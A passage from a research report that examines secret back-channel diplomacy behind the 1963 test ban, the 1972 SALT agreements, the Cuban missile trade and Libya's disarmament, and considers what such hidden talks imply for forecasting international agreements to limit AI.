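# Secret and Unofficial Talks Before Arms Control Agreements, and What They Imply for Forecasts About AI

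## What is a back channel, and why do governments hide arms talks?

Several of the best-known agreements to limit nuclear weapons grew out of talks that the public and most officials in the governments involved didn't know about. This complicates forecasts of whether governments will agree to limit artificial intelligence (AI), because it is unclear how much to infer from the fact that nobody has reported talks on limiting it.

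The United States and China set up a dialogue on AI in September 2026 and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, their leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Nobody has reported a negotiation over binding limits, meaning agreed restrictions on developing or deploying AI that a government commits to keep. AI diplomacy in general has therefore begun, and forecasters only have to interpret the absence of reports about binding limits.

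### Channels and tracks

Arms control is agreed restraint on weapons between governments that may well remain rivals. Agreements can limit how many weapons they build, which kinds, where they put them, and whether they test them. Nonproliferation is the effort to stop more countries from acquiring a weapon, especially a nuclear one. The US-Soviet missile agreements of 1972 are arms control, while the deals over the Libyan and Iranian nuclear programmes are nonproliferation.

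Negotiations usually have a front channel, the acknowledged talks between the delegations that each government has named. A back channel is another official line between the same governments that bypasses those delegations and is unknown to the public and most officials. Wanis-St. John (2006), in *Back-Channel Negotiation*, describes back channels as the "black markets" of negotiation, which may run alongside the front channel or replace it. Back-channel negotiators tend to be closer to the top leader than ordinary diplomats are. Some are national security advisers, some are private individuals whom a president listens to, and occasionally the same chief negotiator works in both channels.

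The historian Richard Moss stressed the word "official" in a lecture for the Nixon Foundation on the channel between Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, and the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin. The channel bypassed the State Department, but it was official because Kissinger spoke for the president.

Diplomats also sort talks by who takes part. In Track I, officials act for their governments, so it includes both front and back channels. Track II brings together private experts, scientists or former officials, who cannot commit their governments to anything. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) describes a network of such dialogues between American and Chinese experts at think tanks and universities. Talks that serving officials attend in a private capacity are usually called Track 1.5.

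Talks can move from one category to another. In 1985 South Africa's justice minister, Jacobus Coetsee, discreetly contacted the imprisoned Nelson Mandela, and over the next few years he met him in prisons, hospitals and private homes. He informed President P. W. Botha only afterwards. Botha authorised the talks and demanded that other cabinet members not be told at first. Wanis-St. John treats that authorisation as turning Coetsee's initiative into official secret talks. A Track II meeting can become a back channel in the same way, once its participants receive a mandate.

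For a forecast, it matters a great deal whether governments hide only the content of their talks or the fact that they are talking at all. Suppose two countries, Arland and Belmar, have both tested a new missile. They announce that their delegations will meet in Geneva, then refuse for six months to discuss what is on the table. These are closed talks, and the public knows that an agreement may be coming but not what will be in it. Now suppose instead that Arland's security adviser meets Belmar's deputy foreign minister at a holiday lodge while both governments deny any contact. These are hidden talks. Only a treaty from the hidden talks would have no reported negotiation before it, so a forecaster who counts the Geneva talks as a "secret negotiation" will overstate how often agreements arrive that way.

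The two can also run at once, with delegations meeting in Geneva while the real bargaining happens at the lodge. Sa'eb Eraqat, who negotiated with Israel for the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in both front and back channels, made almost the same distinction in an interview with Wanis-St. John. He favoured "off-media" talks because "the pressure of the media kills the negotiations", but he believed the Israelis used the true back channels to seek concessions he had just refused them.

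### What secrecy does for a negotiator

The usual explanations for secrecy rest on formal models and case studies. Formal models, which treat bargaining as a game between calculating players, can show that a motive for secrecy is logically consistent, but not how often negotiators act on it. Case studies can show negotiators acting on the motive, but most of those in this literature cover peace processes and crises rather than arms talks. Researchers can study only the hidden talks that somebody later disclosed.

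The most basic attraction of a back channel is deniability. A government that meets openly with an adversary has already made a concession. It may have sworn never to talk before a ceasefire, or never to recognise the other side, and its opponents at home will call the meeting a surrender. Wanis-St. John calls this the cost of entry. Israeli officials and the PLO were meeting secretly from 1985, in years when Israel outlawed such contacts. Pruitt (2008), in *Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict*, likewise points out that a secret channel lets a government talk to an adversary that has not met its preconditions. A negotiator can also ask, "If we closed the northern base, would you let inspectors in?", and if the answer is no, the government can deny having made the offer.

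The alternative may be to wait for the other side to move first, which is also dangerous. The paper *back channel negotiations*, on the Harvard page of the economist Richard Zeckhauser, models this danger as a simple game called Dangerous Waiting, in which the threat of hostilities lasts until both enemies agree to de-escalate. Its example is the exchange of threats between the United States and North Korea.

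A private threat can be effective even though the government making it can disown it, according to a bargaining model in Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007). In the standard theory of crises, a public threat is credible because the leader who makes it would be punished at home for backing down, a penalty political scientists call an audience cost. A leader can abandon a private threat without this penalty, so the theory holds that the other side shouldn't believe it. Kurizaki's model adds a domestic audience for the leader who receives the threat. Secrecy shields that leader from punishment at home for giving in, which makes giving in easier. In equilibrium, a private threat can therefore be as compelling as a fully credible public one, though it is still less credible. Kurizaki illustrates the logic with the Alaska boundary dispute.

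His model is about threats in a crisis. Applying it to an offer of mutual limits requires assuming that accepting limits looks like yielding. That is often true in arms talks, but the model doesn't establish it. There is some evidence that leaders listen to private messages. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018) used machine learning to analyze more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. It found that private statements shifted the White House's view of Soviet resolve more than public statements did, and that actions shifted it more than either.

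Secrecy also delays opposition from people who would stop the deal. Wanis-St. John uses the term "spoilers" for groups, domestic or foreign, that have an interest in seeing talks fail. They cannot mobilise against a negotiation they have not heard of, and a text may be signed before they find out. Negotiators can shut out allies and mediators for similar reasons. An Armenian security official once flew to Azerbaijan's capital to settle ceasefire terms directly, bypassing the mediation led by Russia and the United States. For nine months in 1995, Israeli and Palestinian teams rotated among cities and hotels to avoid the press and their opponents, and used meetings between Israel's foreign minister, Shimon Peres, and the PLO chairman, Yasir Arafat, as cover. An outsider who followed those meetings would have known that the two sides were talking but missed the channel in which they were settling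 the main concepts of the next agreement.

An audience also affects how negotiators behave. In *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, the economists John Fingleton and Michael Raith model two agents who bargain on behalf of others. The people they represent do not know how good the agents are at reading the other side. When those people can watch the whole process, less skilled agents bargain more aggressively than they would in private, in order to pass for skilled ones. The political scientist David Stasavage reached a related conclusion with a formal model in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004). Representatives who bargain in public have a reason to take uncompromising positions to prove their loyalty to their constituents, and talks can break down as a result. However, secrecy makes it harder for constituents to hold their representatives to account.

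Strictly, these two models explain only closed talks, in which people at home know that someone is bargaining for them and see the outcome but not the moves. *Negotiating with your mouth full* also concerns closed talks. It draws on data from the Council of the European Union between 1990 and 2019 and argues that opening formal meetings to the public gives negotiators an incentive to move sensitive business into informal breaks. The argument for why a government would hide that talks exist at all relies on spoilers and the cost of entry, and the evidence for these is mainly case studies. The cost of entry should also matter less between governments that already recognise each other and meet in public, as Washington and Beijing do.

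Leaders sometimes use back channels to avoid people in their own government. Moss, who studied the Kissinger-Dobrynin channel using the White House tapes and both men's records, gives leaks as a main reason for it. There were dozens of leaks within two weeks of Nixon's inauguration, some about arms control negotiations. The White House could also use the channel to trade across departmental lines, offering movement on arms in return for movement on commerce, which Nixon and Kissinger called linkage. Stackhouse (2013), in *Détente or Razryadka*, credits the channel with building the trust that made progress possible, away from the State Department, the media and the public. There were less respectable motives too. Kissinger used the channel to gradually reduce the responsibilities of the secretary of state, William Rogers, and Moss notes that controlling when a breakthrough happens can help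 a president at home.

A back channel can also help a government learn whether the other side's negotiators can deliver what they promise. *Negotiating peace in the shadows*, a study of peace processes, lists establishing each other's authority as one motive for covert contact between long-time enemies. One side might ask for a small act that only the top leader could order, such as a changed phrase in a speech, and then watch for it. Wanis-St. John observes that a government with two channels open can also make a different proposal in each and compare the replies. In the Iranian case, Oman's foreign minister carried messages between the governments. Moss describes using such a channel to find out where formal negotiation is needed and where it is hopeless.

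### What secrecy costs

Secret talks leave out some people who would have caught mistakes and some who will later have to carry out the agreement. Israel's army had no part in the secret 1993 talks near Oslo that produced mutual recognition between Israel and the PLO. According to the Palestinian negotiator Hassan Asfour, this exclusion led the military leadership to take harder positions when it joined the next round, on withdrawal from Gaza and Jericho. During negotiations on the 1995 interim agreement, understandings from the secret channel did not always reach the large delegations working out the details, so some negotiators worried about implementation. *Secrecy, Uncertainty, and Trust* (Corredor and Anderson, 2024) adds that the secrecy and limited trust of back-channel peace talks regularly keep women out.

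The backlash against secret talks comes later. Uri Savir, one of Israel's negotiators at Oslo, told Wanis-St. John that the method had brought "a detachment from public opinion", since nobody can prepare voters for a deal that is being kept secret from them. Opposition grew on both sides. An Israeli opponent of the peace process killed Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin in November 1995, and the government elected the following May suspended and renegotiated withdrawals its predecessor had agreed to. Wanis-St. John concludes that back channels are good at producing early breakthroughs, but that constant reliance on them brings diminishing and eventually negative returns. He bases this on one conflict, in which bombings and settlement building also fed opposition, and he offers his conclusions as propositions for others to test on cases such as the US-Soviet missile talks.

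Commitments made in back channels can be weak. In a working paper, *An Assessment of Back Channel Diplomacy*, Wanis-St. John observes that the freedom to go beyond official positions implies "little, if any, binding quality". From September 1994 to October 1995, the Israeli minister Yossi Beilin and the senior PLO official Mahmoud Abbas secretly led work on a draft framework for the hardest questions, including Jerusalem, refugees and borders. Beilin says he kept Peres informed but not Rabin. After Rabin's assassination, neither side thought it feasible to reveal the draft, let alone adopt it. Pruitt warns that heavy use of back channels can produce flimsy agreements with too narrow a base of support, though he thinks negotiators can avoid this if they take the time to build a broad coalition.

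Wanis-St. John similarly recommends secrecy early on, then gradually less of it while leaders build public support. The need for ratification also pushes leaders toward openness. According to a Tufts University event report, ratification can falter when domestic audiences feel blindsided. A treaty that needs a legislature's consent must become public before it is binding, so secret talks shorten the public's warning but don't eliminate it. The public isn't guaranteed any warning of an agreement that leaders can conclude on their own authority.

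## How did private channels shape the 1963 test ban and the 1972 missile agreements?

The back channel between Kissinger and Dobrynin helped produce the two missile agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The official talks were public knowledge, but Nixon and Kissinger hid this second negotiation about the same weapons, even from their own chief negotiator. It is now the best-documented back channel in arms control. Nixon secretly taped about 100 conversations on SALT between February and May 1971, and in 2007 the State Department, working with the Russian Foreign Ministry, published Kissinger's and Dobrynin's accounts of their meetings.

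### A deadlock over missile defences

President Lyndon Johnson announced in July 1968 that the two countries would start talks on strategic weapons, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia a month later ended that plan. Under Nixon, delegations met in Helsinki on 17 November 1969 and then alternated between Helsinki and Vienna. Gerard Smith, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led the American delegation, and Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet one.

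The missile talks stalled over whether to limit defences alone. Both countries were working on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. Such defences give the other side a reason to build more missiles, so it is hard to limit the two kinds of weapon separately. The Soviets had a small ABM system around Moscow and were adding long-range missiles quickly. The Americans had stopped adding missiles but were preparing to put several warheads on each, and Nixon planned an ABM system called Safeguard with up to 12 sites. In December 1970 the Soviets formally proposed an ABM agreement first, with offensive weapons left for later. According to Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control*, the White House refused because Nixon and Kissinger regarded Safeguard as their leverage for slowing the Soviet missile programme, and an ABM-only deal would have given it away.

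Safeguard, the American missile defence system, wasn't very good leverage. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) recounts that in August 1969 Safeguard's funding survived in the Senate only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie. In January 1971 two of Kissinger's staff told him that Congress was highly unlikely to pay for defending cities and other wide areas. They also estimated that, against the worst threat projected for 1979, four Safeguard sites would save only about ten more land-based missiles than no defence would.

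### Kissinger's offer and the long wait

On 9 January 1971, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger told Ambassador Dobrynin at the Soviet embassy that the United States would accept an ABM agreement. In return, the two sides had to keep working on offensive limits and freeze new starts of land-based missiles until they reached a formal agreement on those limits. Kissinger hoped to settle the basic issues in February. The leaders would then exchange letters or public statements, and the delegations in Vienna would work out the rest. He added that submarines might need some special provision, but when Dobrynin asked what he meant, he said he had no specific proposal.

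*Kissinger Conspired With Soviet Ambassador* (Burr, 2007) presents Dobrynin's own record alongside Kissinger's. According to Dobrynin, Kissinger explained the hurry by saying that the 1972 presidential election made 1971 realistically the only year left. Kissinger had already gone beyond the official position in early 1970, when he told Dobrynin privately that Washington might consider a limited agreement. Smith's delegation was still trying to negotiate a comprehensive one, and Burr thinks Kissinger's message can only have undermined the delegation.

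Dobrynin returned on 23 January and asked whether the freeze would cover the quality of missiles or only their number, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from that meeting. Kissinger replied that it would cover only the number, since nobody could verify the rest. Limiting only the number also left the Americans free to keep adding warheads. Dobrynin suggested that he and Kissinger do the preparatory work for an agreement to be concluded at a summit. Meanwhile, the delegations in Vienna could conclude a smaller agreement on accidental war, "in order to show some progress".

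On 4 and 10 February Dobrynin confirmed that the Soviet leadership accepted the combination in principle, although it still preferred an ABM agreement alone. Kissinger thought he nearly had a deal, and the American side drafted a letter, dated 17 February, with specific dates for the freeze. The Soviet counter-draft included almost no dates. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger told Nixon that the counter-draft in effect repeated the formal Soviet position. Dobrynin asked for something shorter, because Moscow could not readily focus on dates before the Communist Party Congress, which met from 30 March to 9 April. The two men agreed to try more general wording, which later caused trouble.

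Dobrynin was in Moscow for much of the period from February to April. On the tapes, Nixon and Kissinger wait anxiously for his return and speculate about a fight between Soviet hawks and doves. The official negotiators, who worked in Vienna from 15 March, knew nothing about any of this. On 26 March Smith formally proposed that the United States keep four ABM sites, all protecting missiles, and the Soviet Union only the one around Moscow. Nixon had insisted on the proposal although he knew the delegation thought it nonnegotiable. Soviet negotiators found it absurd and asked why the Americans wouldn't return to the earlier idea of one site for each capital, on which the two sides had largely agreed.

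In late April Kissinger told Nixon that the Soviets had accepted the basic terms, but they had not quite accepted his version of them. In a note that the State Department has published, the Soviets called the freeze acceptable in principle, with the details to be discussed after an ABM agreement. Kissinger wrote a different formula in the margin, under which the two sides would finish the freeze and the ABM agreement at the same time.

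### The two channels collide

Kissinger was angry when he spoke to Dobrynin by telephone on the morning of 11 May 1971. Smith had just told him that Semenov was offering an ABM agreement combined with a freeze on offensive missiles. These were the main lines of Kissinger's own proposal, which Smith had never heard of.

The events in Vienna can be reconstructed from the transcript in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Semenov raised the combination at a dinner on 4 May, speaking from a written brief. At a reception two days later, two junior Soviet delegates took aside Raymond Garthoff, the executive secretary of the American delegation, and stressed the significance of Semenov's statement. That Sunday, Semenov spent five hours on a boat with Smith and, as Smith understood him, went into detail.

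Smith wanted to reply. Kissinger couldn't let him negotiate the deal, but he couldn't explain why either. He complained to Dobrynin that he couldn't disown the Soviet terms "because no one knows I have talked with you". He warned that Nixon would see either confusion in Moscow or a deliberate attempt to go around him, and would take it as a personal affront. Dobrynin answered that Semenov had no authority to make such an offer and that this was "just a delegation fishing". Reading from a telegram, he said Semenov had denied going beyond the old Soviet position, in which the freeze came after the ABM agreement.

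It is still unclear what Semenov was doing. Dobrynin said at one point that the Soviet delegates knew nothing about the private talks, and at another that Moscow had told Semenov not to talk. Semenov had certainly known something earlier. By Dobrynin's account, Kissinger was irritated in December 1970 that Semenov had let slip to Smith that the two governments were secretly discussing a summit. Burr thinks that Semenov was simply offering an outdated version of the Soviet position, and that Kissinger was upset because the negotiators in Vienna might reach a deal first and take the credit. The transcript fits that reading, but it also shows a practical problem. If Smith had formally answered Semenov, the Soviets would have had two American positions, one of them from a negotiator who didn't know about the other.

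Kissinger used the episode to press Dobrynin to settle the remaining points quickly, and on 12 May the Soviets gave him a text that no longer restricted ABM systems to the two capitals.

### Who did not know

Nixon and Kissinger had hidden the channel's existence from Secretary of State William Rogers, Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird, and Smith and his whole delegation. The White House was worried about leaks and believed that officials who favoured compromise would give too much away. Nixon also wanted credit for an agreement to help his re-election campaign, and feared that Rogers and Smith would get it instead. He often mentioned how much Kennedy had gained politically from the test ban. Dobrynin told Moscow in a cable of 14 February that the White House wanted secrecy until the outcome was clear, and that it had "generally sidelined" the State Department.

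Nixon prepared a way to claim that he had consulted Rogers, his secretary of state. At a meeting with Rogers on 26 February, he vaguely mentioned the possibility of "writing a letter or something", and in May he cited that remark as evidence of consultation.

Kissinger told Smith over breakfast on 19 May, the day before the announcement. Smith's note, another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*, records that Smith cared about the product rather than the process and thought the product was good. But he found the drafting imprecise and told Kissinger that he could take no responsibility for it. The note dates the first contact with Dobrynin to 7 or 8 January and the announcement to 21 May, but the department's editors found no record of a meeting before 9 January, and Nixon spoke on 20 May. Rogers took it worse than Smith, and told Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, that he didn't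 need to be involved but did have to be informed. That afternoon the senior members of the SALT delegation met Nixon and reported on the negotiations, still unaware that he had settled the framework without them. Smith was to tell them that evening.

At noon on 20 May Nixon read a joint statement on television. In it, the two governments announced that they would concentrate that year on an agreement to limit ABM systems, and that "together with" concluding it they would agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons. Nixon said the breakthrough had come from negotiations at the highest level, but not who had conducted them. Some reporters credited Smith and Semenov, which annoyed Nixon.

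### What the secrecy cost

The words "together with" concealed a disagreement that Kissinger already knew about. He had wanted the two sides to negotiate defences and missiles in parallel. On 12 and 13 May he tried to strengthen the wording of the leaders' letter by replacing "discussed" with "elaborated" or "worked on". Dobrynin warned that going back to Moscow would take another two weeks, and offered an oral assurance instead. Kissinger accepted this and recorded the American understanding in a memorandum. Within days of the announcement, the Soviet delegation in Vienna said it would turn to the freeze only after the ABM agreement was complete. The delegations were still arguing over the order when they reconvened in Helsinki on 8 July, and they needed almost another year to produce texts the leaders could sign.

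Kissinger's handling of submarines was a worse mistake. On 9 January he had left open whether the freeze would cover them. On 28 January, in Burr's account, he more or less casually went along with Dobrynin's wish to exclude submarine-launched missiles. The Soviets were building missile submarines rapidly, and no specialist was there to tell Kissinger what he was conceding. Dobrynin wrote to Moscow that Kissinger was apprehensive about discussing details for fear of being caught out. Dobrynin could consult Foreign Ministry experts who knew about the channel, so the secrecy hurt the American side more.

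When the American delegation later tried to include submarine missiles, the Soviets refused, saying that the understanding between Kissinger and Dobrynin was still valid. Kissinger then had to use the channel to fix the problem he had created there. In January 1972 he began to share some of Dobrynin's remarks with Smith, "strictly for your own information". *Backchannel Message From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* set out three options that Dobrynin had raised. Kissinger got an important point backwards, reporting that the Soviets would rather limit missiles than boats, and had to send a correction on 29 January. Rogers, the secretary of state, knew even less than Smith. On 4 February Kissinger told Dobrynin what Rogers did and did not know, including that Rogers was unaware of Nixon's proposal on missile submarines. Dobrynin called the situation "unique"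 in his report.

The Soviets had not yet agreed either. On 15 February, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, Dobrynin objected that a freeze would stop a Soviet submarine programme already under way while the Americans prepared to start a new one. The official historians who edited the American records describe the messages between Smith and Kissinger as "a dialogue of miscommunication", and sometimes outright misunderstanding.

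### From the secret trip to the signing

Kissinger flew to Moscow in April 1972, again in secret, to prepare for the summit. On 22 April he and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, discussed SALT and made progress on both of the main open questions, through solutions that had quite different origins.

In 1972, the two SALT teams took a cross-country skiing trip to Lapland. On the flight back to Helsinki, Garthoff, a member of the American delegation, told two Soviet colleagues that he personally could imagine letting each country defend its capital and one missile field, with 100 ABM interceptors at each. The Soviets treated this as an official American initiative, and a few days later Brezhnev read it out to Kissinger as a proposal. Kissinger was irritated to recognise his own delegation's work, but he accepted the proposal, and it went into the 1972 ABM treaty.

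The submarine numbers came from the back channel. Brezhnev offered a ceiling of 62 Soviet submarines with 950 missile launchers, based on what Kissinger had been telling Dobrynin. In Burr's view, this allowed Moscow the fleet it had wanted all along. The Soviets would have to retire some older missiles in exchange, but the White House still had to browbeat Rogers and Smith into accepting the figures. The details remained in dispute throughout the summit. On 25 May, the day before the signing, Kissinger cabled Smith from Moscow to defend a compromise on about 60 short-range missiles in old diesel submarines.

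Nixon and Brezhnev signed two documents on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty, which had no end date, allowed each country to defend only two areas against ballistic missiles. The Interim Agreement froze certain categories of offensive missiles for five years. Smith's delegation stayed in Helsinki until that day because Nixon and Kissinger did not want to share the attention. Typists were still redoing parts of the treaty when the delegation arrived in Moscow.

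### Was SALT likely without the channel?

In *Message From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger told Nixon from Moscow that the result on SALT was "100 percent due to the private channel" and the meetings there. This can't be right about the ABM sites, because that formula came from Garthoff's conversation on the aeroplane. It is also hard to reconcile with the text of the treaty, which the delegations negotiated word by word. For instance, they took from July 1971 to February 1972 to settle how to treat future technologies such as laser defences.

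Some limit on missile defences was probably coming anyway. The Soviets had responded favourably in the spring of 1970 to limiting defences to the two capitals, and they reaffirmed this position in August. Congress also didn't want to pay for Safeguard, the American missile defence system. Burr judges that the momentum towards sharp ABM limits was irresistible by the middle of 1971, if not before. Smith went further in his memoirs, arguing that the Soviets had wanted to link limits on offensive and defensive weapons from the beginning and had only partly moved away from this in late 1970. In his view, Kissinger's breakthrough recovered a link that had been on offer before.

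An ABM agreement would probably have been reached without the private channel, but the freeze on offensive missiles, and having both agreements ready for a summit in May 1972, probably owed a good deal to it. The formal talks stagnated from the autumn of 1970 to the spring of 1971, and Nixon would not sign an ABM agreement on its own. Semenov offered the same compromise in May 1971, but the Soviet leadership had accepted Kissinger's version in principle three months earlier, so his offer isn't independent evidence that the delegations would have found it unaided. Nixon and Kissinger maintained that the normal bureaucratic process could never have produced the agreements, but this can't be tested because they never put the offer of 9 January through that process.

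In early 1971, the visible talks were stuck while the secret ones were making progress. An outsider would therefore have underestimated the chance of an agreement, but would have known that the two governments had been negotiating over exactly these weapons for more than a year.

### The 1963 test ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground. Like SALT, it came out of a public negotiation. American, British and Soviet delegations opened test ban talks in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and from March 1962 the talks continued in an eighteen-nation disarmament committee. On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties there. One banned all tests and required on-site inspections to check whether suspicious tremors were earthquakes or bombs. The other left out underground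 tests, so it needed no inspections. The Soviet Union rejected both. Newspaper readers that summer could therefore have known roughly what the treaty signed a year later would say.

The private exchanges mostly concerned the more ambitious draft. President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, had been writing to each other confidentially since 1961. On 19 December 1962, less than two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote that he would accept two or three inspections a year. He believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet deputy foreign minister that this would be enough. Kennedy replied on 28 December that the only number Dean remembered mentioning was between eight and ten. As in the 1971 misunderstanding about submarines, a negotiator said something in a private conversation, the two sides had no agreed record of it, and the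 Soviet leadership based a decision on what it thought it had heard. The governments made the letters public in January 1963. The Americans later came down to seven, but Khrushchev stayed at three.

Norman Cousins then tried to clear up the confusion. He edited the magazine *Saturday Review*, was a prominent campaigner against nuclear testing, and had no government position. He had first met Khrushchev in Moscow in December 1962, chiefly on an errand for Pope John XXIII, though he had spoken to Kennedy beforehand and carried Kennedy's good wishes. On 12 April 1963 he visited Khrushchev again, at his retreat on the Black Sea, with a message from Kennedy that the misunderstanding over test ban inspections had been an honest one.

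According to Cousins, Khrushchev said he had persuaded his ministers to accept three inspections, but the Americans had then asked for eight, which made him look foolish. He wouldn't go back to his colleagues with a higher number. Cousins reported this to Kennedy on 22 April and soon afterwards urged him to give a speech that offered the Soviet Union a new start. Cousins doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories. He was a private citizen, like the participants in Track II, and had no authority to bargain, but he delivered a president's message to a head of government and brought back an answer.

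The leaders were exchanging official letters at the same time. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, sent Khrushchev a joint letter dated 15 April, offering to send senior envoys to Moscow. Khrushchev replied on 8 May with many complaints about inspections, but he agreed to receive the envoys. In a letter of 8 June, he agreed to hold talks in mid-July.

Two days later, on 10 June, Kennedy announced at American University in Washington that the three governments would soon hold high-level talks in Moscow on a comprehensive test ban. He also promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. His speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, had drafted the speech with a small group at the White House, and the departments that would normally have cleared it saw it only at the last moment. After the speech, very little about the negotiation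 was secret except the bargaining. On 2 July, Khrushchev said publicly in East Berlin that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests.

The envoys, Averell Harriman for the United States and Lord Hailsham for Britain, negotiated with Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko from 15 to 25 July. In this report's terms, the talks were closed rather than hidden. The Western side brought its August 1962 draft of a partial ban, and much of the work was editing it. China's nuclear program was the one subject that stayed hidden. Kennedy had instructed Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would help stop China from developing nuclear weapons, or would accept American action to stop it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. The foreign ministers signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August, and the US Senate gave its consent on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. The public had eight weeks' notice between Kennedy's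 speech and the signing, after nearly five years of test ban talks.

Cousins was probably not essential to the 1963 treaty. The partial ban had already been proposed, and it avoided the dispute over inspections. After the Cuban crisis both leaders had reasons to want an agreement, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him another. Macmillan had also been pressing Kennedy for years. Cousins's report helped Kennedy understand that Khrushchev felt cheated and was not merely being stubborn. It may also have influenced the tone of Kennedy's speech, but the evidence for this comes largely from Cousins himself. The leaders' confidential letters mattered more, since they arranged the Moscow meeting, but they were ordinary diplomacy, and ambassadors could have conveyed the same invitation. None of the private exchanges achieved their main aim, a ban on all tests.

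### The Jupiter missiles

Governments negotiated SALT and the test ban partly in secret and then published the agreements, but in the Cuban missile crisis they kept part of the agreement itself secret. The Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, and on 27 October 1962 Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey in exchange for the Soviet Union withdrawing its own from Cuba. The United States had stationed fifteen of these medium-range nuclear missiles in Turkey under a NATO arrangement.

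That evening the president's brother, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, met Dobrynin at the Justice Department. He repeated the public offer, a promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviet missiles left. He added a private assurance that the Jupiters would be gone from Turkey within four or five months, but said the United States could not present this as part of a deal. Only about nine Americans, including the two Kennedys but not Vice President Johnson, knew about the assurance. They didn't tell the Turkish government or the other NATO allies, who would have objected to trading their defences under Soviet pressure.

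Khrushchev announced on 28 October that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. He also sent a confidential letter that spelled out the arrangement on Turkey. Robert Kennedy returned it to Dobrynin because he didn't want a written record. The Americans dismantled the Jupiters in Turkey by the end of April 1963 and described their removal as modernisation, since submarines in the Mediterranean would replace them. Outsiders could see the Soviet demand and, six months later, the removal, but senior officials told Congress that there had been no trade.

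The deal stayed secret for about two decades. Robert Kennedy's memoir, published in 1969 after his death, described the conversation but played down the deal. Six former officials acknowledged the assurance in *Time* in 1982, and in 1989 Sorensen admitted that he had edited the memoir to make the deal less explicit. In the meantime, many Americans had concluded from an incomplete account of the crisis that firmness alone makes an adversary retreat.

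It is now more doubtful that the private assurance was necessary. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, working with Soviet records, concluded that Khrushchev had decided to withdraw before the report of Robert Kennedy's offer reached him. Dean Rusk, President Kennedy's secretary of state, revealed in 1987 that the president had also prepared a way for the United Nations to propose the same trade publicly, which he could then have accepted. On this evidence, the crisis was fairly likely to end without the secret offer. But the offer made it less risky for Khrushchev to keep to his decision and spared Kennedy from making the trade in public.

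## How did secret talks lead to the nuclear deals with Libya and Iran?

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It had been negotiating in secret with the United States and Britain for nine months, as Salama recounts in *Was Libyan WMD Disarmament a Significant Success for Nonproliferation?* The public had not known about these talks, as it had about the negotiations that led to the test ban and SALT. The Iranian nuclear deals of 2013 and 2015 were closer to SALT, because Iran was already negotiating openly with six world powers when American diplomats began to meet Iranians in secret.

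### Libya approaches British intelligence

Muammar Gaddafi had wanted a nuclear bomb almost since he took power in 1969. The United States imposed comprehensive sanctions on Libya in 1986, and the United Nations added its own in 1992 in response to the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, which had killed 270 people. In 1998 Washington and London decided that the UN sanctions would end if Libya handed over two suspects in the bombing for trial, but that the American sanctions would stay until it gave up its weapons programmes.

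Libya surrendered the suspects in April 1999, and secret talks with both governments began the next month, according to *They Will Laugh at Us* (Pauly, 2025), a study of why Gaddafi disarmed. William Burns, the diplomat who later led the secret talks with Iran, took over the American side in October 2001. He told the Libyans that Washington had solid evidence of their programmes, but they admitted nothing. At about the same time, Libya paid at least $100 million for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. The seller was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist who ran a black market in nuclear technology.

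Britain kept trying, sending emissaries to Gaddafi in 2002, and that October Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote to him proposing negotiations. Meanwhile, Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam was looking for his own intelligence back channel, but Miller reports in *How Gadhafi Lost His Groove* that the CIA showed little interest in him.

In March 2003, shortly before the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, Saif and Libya's intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, told the British intelligence service MI6 that they wanted to "clear the air" about Libya's weapons, and asked the British to bring in the Americans. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) uses memoirs and interviews with nine former officials to reconstruct what followed. Tobey had served on President George W. Bush's National Security Council staff. A British officer flew to Washington on 20 March, the day the war began, and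 within a week Bush and Blair had agreed to find out whether Libya was serious.

The United States and Britain used intelligence officers for the talks with Libya. MI6 and the CIA already had a channel, having met Libyan officials secretly for years, mainly about terrorism. The talks were also easier to deny this way, because intelligence officers don't have to account publicly for where they go. Tobey adds that diplomats might have felt obliged to answer the Libyans' tirades, whereas an intelligence officer's job is to listen. Stephen Kappes of the CIA and Mark Allen of MI6 did most of the talking.

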